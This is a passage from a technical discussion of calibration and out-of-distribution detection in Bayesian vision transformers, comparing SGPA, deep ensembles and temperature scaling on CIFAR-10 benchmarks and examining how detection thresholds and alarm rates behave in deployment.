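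An ordinary ViT that Chen and Li reported only in their appendix shows the opposite case, poor calibration with good detection. It used dot-product attention and was trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. Its ECE was 0.153, the highest of all the models, compared with 0.009 for SGPA. Yet its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.825, higher than SGPA's 0.801 and level with the deep ensemble's 0.823. It also did slightly better than SGPA against mini-ImageNet and equally well against SVHN. The ordinary ViT classified 89.0% of the test images correctly and SGPA 84.8%, so its higher accuracy probably explains its strength as a detector.

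Calibration and detection often improve together. In the table above, the deep ensemble beat SGPA on every measure because averaging several networks raises accuracy and makes wrong predictions less confident, and the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images. A method like this can improve both calibration and detection without one causing the other.

### Temperature scaling and the order of images

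A cleaner test would be to change a network's calibration without changing the network itself. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise NLL on a validation set. It leaves the predicted classes unchanged. In the unaugmented CIFAR-10 experiment, it lowered the plain model's ECE from 0.208 to 0.136 and its NLL from 1.34 to 0.83. Chen and Li did not include it in their detection tests, reasoning that it is meant to calibrate uncertainty on ID data.

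With two classes, temperature scaling cannot affect detection by maximum softmax probability. The top probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|f_1-f_2|/T}},$$

which rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature. The image with the larger gap therefore always has the higher confidence, and AUROC stays the same however much ECE improves.

With more classes, confidence depends on the gap $g_j$ between the leading logit and every other one:

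$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j}e^{-g_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with logits further below the top one, so confidence can fall faster for an image with several distant competing classes than for an image with one close competitor. The earlier example with logits (4, 3, −10) and (4, 2, 2) used a temperature of 1,000, but the order reverses at a much lower temperature. The second image has the higher confidence at $T=1$ and the lower confidence above about $T=1.44$. This change corrects the order if the second image is the unfamiliar one, but makes it wrong if the first is. The validation labels used to choose $T$ contain no information about which case applies.

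If a Bayesian method scales the logits of each sampled prediction before averaging, changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence, even with two classes. Suppose two sampled predictions have logit gaps of 6 and 0 for one image, and 1.2 and 1.2 for another. The average top-class probabilities are 0.75 and 0.77 at $T=1$, but 0.73 and 0.65 at $T=2$.

Xu and colleagues object that a single temperature treats all predictions alike, and propose using two temperatures for different regions of confidence and uncertainty. This gives more control over calibration, but it could also change the ranking of images in new ways, because two images with similar logits may fall in different regions. A developer who recalibrates a detector by any of these methods has to check AUROC again and reset the threshold, because the scores have changed.

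### Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression. The benchmark measures robustness and calibration under shift, not detection of new classes.

Mahfoozi and colleagues evaluated five attention or output-layer designs on it in their 2026 paper, using models trained only on clean images.

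| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, severity 1 | ECE, severity 3 | ECE, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 50.3% |
| SNGP output layer | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 50.8% |
| SGPA | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.161 | 44.1% |
| RFF-CGP | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.197 | 49.0% |
| RFF-GPA | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 51.4% |

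SGPA was the best calibrated on clean images, and RFF-GPA on corrupted ones. RFF-GPA's lead over SGPA in ECE is small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap at every severity. Its lead in accuracy is clearer, at seven to ten points throughout. Distance awareness did not improve calibration here, since SNGP and ordinary attention were almost equally well calibrated on both clean and corrupted images.

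In a separate comparison, *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Huu and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlated GP designs were better calibrated than kernel attention without an uncertainty method. Averaged over all corruption types, ECE was 0.192 for CGPT and 0.249 for its sparse version, SCGPT. Kernel attention alone had an ECE of 0.304 with separate query and key projections and 0.292 with a shared projection. Accuracy was similar for all of them, between 58.6% and 61.7%.

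SCGPT's better calibration did not make predictive entropy a better detector. SCGPT's average AUROC with entropy was 69.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 69.8% and 70.0% for the two plain kernel models. Replacing entropy with energy raised SCGPT's AUROC to 77.7%, a much larger change than any from the choice of attention. Energy is not a probability, so ECE does not apply to it.

### Three sets of figures for SGPA

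In the same 2025 comparison, SGPA had an average ECE of 0.487 on CIFAR-10-C, far higher than in the other two papers. The table compares the figures. Those from the original paper and the 2026 re-run are averages over the five severities.

| Source of the SGPA figures | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 60.2% | 1.59 | 0.171 |
| 2025 comparison | 59.7% | 2.63 | 0.487 |
| 2026 re-run | 52.7% | 1.42 | 0.108 |

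An ECE of 0.487 is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 59.7%. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which here could be at most 0.403 because confidence cannot exceed 1. The reported ECE exceeds the corresponding limit in all four groups of corruptions. Strong underconfidence on some images could produce a higher ECE, but SGPA's NLL was worse than 2.30, the NLL of guessing uniformly among ten classes, which is a sign of confident errors.

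A comparison within the same table also suggests that the calculation differed. Kernel attention with a shared projection had almost the same accuracy as SGPA (59.9%) and almost the same NLL (2.59), but its ECE was 0.292. The results on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, suggest the same. The 2025 figures for SGPA's predictive performance and NLL are close to those of Chen and Li, but the largest gap in any bin is 0.71, compared with Chen and Li's 0.31.

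Differences in how ECE was calculated cannot fully explain the discrepancy on CIFAR-10-C, because NLL, which does not use bins, also rose from 1.59 to 2.63. The evaluations may have averaged different numbers of sampled predictions. Averaging probabilities over several samples can only lower NLL relative to the average NLL of the single samples, and it often has little effect on accuracy. The comparison with CGPT depends on which SGPA figure is used, since CGPT's ECE of 0.192 is far better than 0.487 but slightly worse than the 0.171 in SGPA's own paper.

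SGPA's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.9% in the original paper to 66.5% in the 2026 re-run, and its ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.025. Both papers used ViTs with five layers, four heads and vectors of length 128, but much else in the training differed.

| | Original paper | 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 4 × 4 pixels | 2 × 2 pixels |
| Patches per image | 64 | 256 |
| Inducing points per head | 32 | 16 |
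| Input to the classifier | Average of the tokens | Class token |
| Start of training | Weights from 100 epochs of plain kernel attention | Shared recipe, with the KL penalty phased in |

The number of inducing points probably did not lower the accuracy, since Chen and Li also trained a model with 16 per head that still reached 77.9%. Details of the GP may matter more. Their first version of SGPA, without global keys, reached only 64.4%, and a version that left the global terms out of the mean reached 75.1%. Starting from plain kernel attention could also have helped. Changing one of these settings at a time would show how much each contributes.

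The training recipe also affected the baselines. Ordinary dot-product attention had an ECE of 0.270 in the original paper and 0.065 in the re-run, although its accuracy differed by only three points. SGPA therefore removed about 0.21 of calibration error in the original paper and 0.04 in the re-run. Much of its apparent benefit depends on how overconfident the ordinary model was.

The definition of ECE also changed between versions of the SGPA paper. The conference version compared probabilities with labels for all ten classes, while the updated version uses only the top class. Suppose the top probability is too high by 0.20 on average, and the other nine are too low by 0.20 in total. The top-class error is 0.20, but the average error over the ten classes is 0.04, a fifth as large. In the updated paper, the model with 16 inducing points has an ECE of 0.0119, almost exactly a fifth of the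 0.0589 for the model with 32. The 16-point model has a slightly worse NLL, so a real fivefold improvement in calibration seems unlikely. Its ECE may have been calculated with the old definition.

ECE values from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods. A difference in ECE between two models trained and scored with the same code is better evidence, especially if accuracy and NLL support it.

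### Choosing a threshold without OOD images

Developers who have no OOD images usually set the threshold on held-out ID images. To flag 5% of ID images, for example, a developer ranks 5,000 held-out images by score and places the threshold so that the 250 most suspect lie above it. The images must be held out because networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on. A threshold based on training images would be too low, and the detector would raise more false alarms than intended.

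Setting the threshold from held-out ID images limits false alarms however good or bad the score is. If a new ID image comes from the same source as 99 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. A rule that flags it when at most four held-out images score as high or higher therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. This 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, so the false positive rate for any particular threshold will differ somewhat. It will usually lie within 0.6 percentage points of 5% with 5,000 held-out images, but could be off by three percentage points with 200.

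Testing a detector on held-out ID images does not show what share of OOD images it will catch. Two detectors can both flag 5% of ID images while one catches nearly all OOD images and the other misses half, as the comparison of ODIN and SNGP on SVHN showed. The false alarm rate can also drift if the camera or the lighting changes. On severely corrupted images, the accuracy of Chen and Li's SGPA model fell to 48%, and a detector based on the model's entropy would probably flag far more than 5% of them. Those flags are errors only if the operator wants the system to accept such images.

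### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of incoming images are OOD, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of ID images. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 80 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images. Only 80 of the 575 flagged images, or 14%, are OOD.

An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that the image is OOD from 1% to 14%, while no alarm lowers it to 0.2%. But an operator who checks every flagged image will find that six out of seven are familiar, and may start to ignore the alarms. The table shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the OOD share and the false positive rate, assuming the detector catches 80% of OOD images.

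| Share of inputs that are OOD | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate to 1% would also make the detector miss more OOD images. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 80% of them, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

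Even the original example, with a true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 5%, assumes a stronger detector than the SGPA model trained on unaugmented CIFAR-10. An ROC curve through that point has an area under it of at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, because the true positive rate can't fall as the false positive rate rises. SGPA's average AUROCs on the three OOD datasets were all between 0.72 and 0.75.

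The alarm rate is also a weak guide to how many OOD images are arriving. In the example, the detector flags 5.75% of all images, compared with 5% if none were OOD. The difference of 0.75 points is barely larger than the uncertainty in a threshold set on 5,000 images. Someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged images to estimate the OOD share. Inspecting unflagged images too would show what the detector misses, but only 20 of the 9,425 are OOD, so it would take a large sample to find any.

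### Is an uncertain label evidence of an unfamiliar image?

Li and co-authors (2025) raise the more basic objection that uncertainty about an image's label is not evidence that the image is OOD. A detector has to decide whether an image came from the training source, but training on ID labels teaches a network only to estimate which known class fits the image best.

Whether an image is familiar and whether its label is certain are separate questions. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is familiar but has an uncertain label. A striped shirt is unfamiliar to a classifier of horses and zebras, but if the classifier relies on stripes, it will label the shirt "zebra" with high confidence. Better calibration on photographs of horses and zebras would not correct this error, because stripes do identify zebras in those photographs.

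Good calibration can even limit how well entropy detects OOD images. Suppose that 10% of the ID images in a two-class problem are ambiguous, with each label equally likely. A perfectly calibrated model that recognises the ambiguity gives these images the maximum entropy of 0.693 nats. OOD images can at best tie with them, so AUROC is at most 0.95, which it reaches if every OOD image has maximum entropy. An overconfident model that gave the ambiguous images lower entropy could exceed this limit.

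Mutual information measures disagreement among the sampled models, so it does not flag an ambiguous image when they all give it the same uncertain prediction. But the models may also agree on an OOD image, which mutual information would then miss. For example, if every plausible model has learned to identify zebras by their stripes, they will all label a striped shirt "zebra".

Label uncertainty is evidence that an image is OOD if OOD images tend to have more uncertain labels than ID ones, and they do. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, every method that Chen and Li tested had an AUROC above 0.6 on all six tasks, compared with 0.5 for chance. The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim about evidence, but it is convincing as a claim about guarantees. The association depends on the particular network and datasets, and nothing in the training ensures that it will hold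 for other kinds of unfamiliar images.

A third reply is to question the goal of detecting OOD images. In medicine, a clinician mainly needs to know which predictions to distrust, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues, who work on chest radiographs, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions, accordingly train networks with a loss that penalises confident errors and uncertain correct predictions. By this standard, some of the false alarms in the deployment example are useful. If the classifier had mislabelled 300 of the 495 flagged ID images, then 380 of the 575 alarms, or 66%, would have stopped a wrong answer, even though only 80 involved an OOD image.

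This reply justifies using uncertainty to decide which predictions a person should check, but not using predictive entropy to test where an image came from. AUROC on an OOD benchmark would not measure how useful entropy is for choosing predictions to check, because the benchmark counts all 495 flagged ID images as errors.
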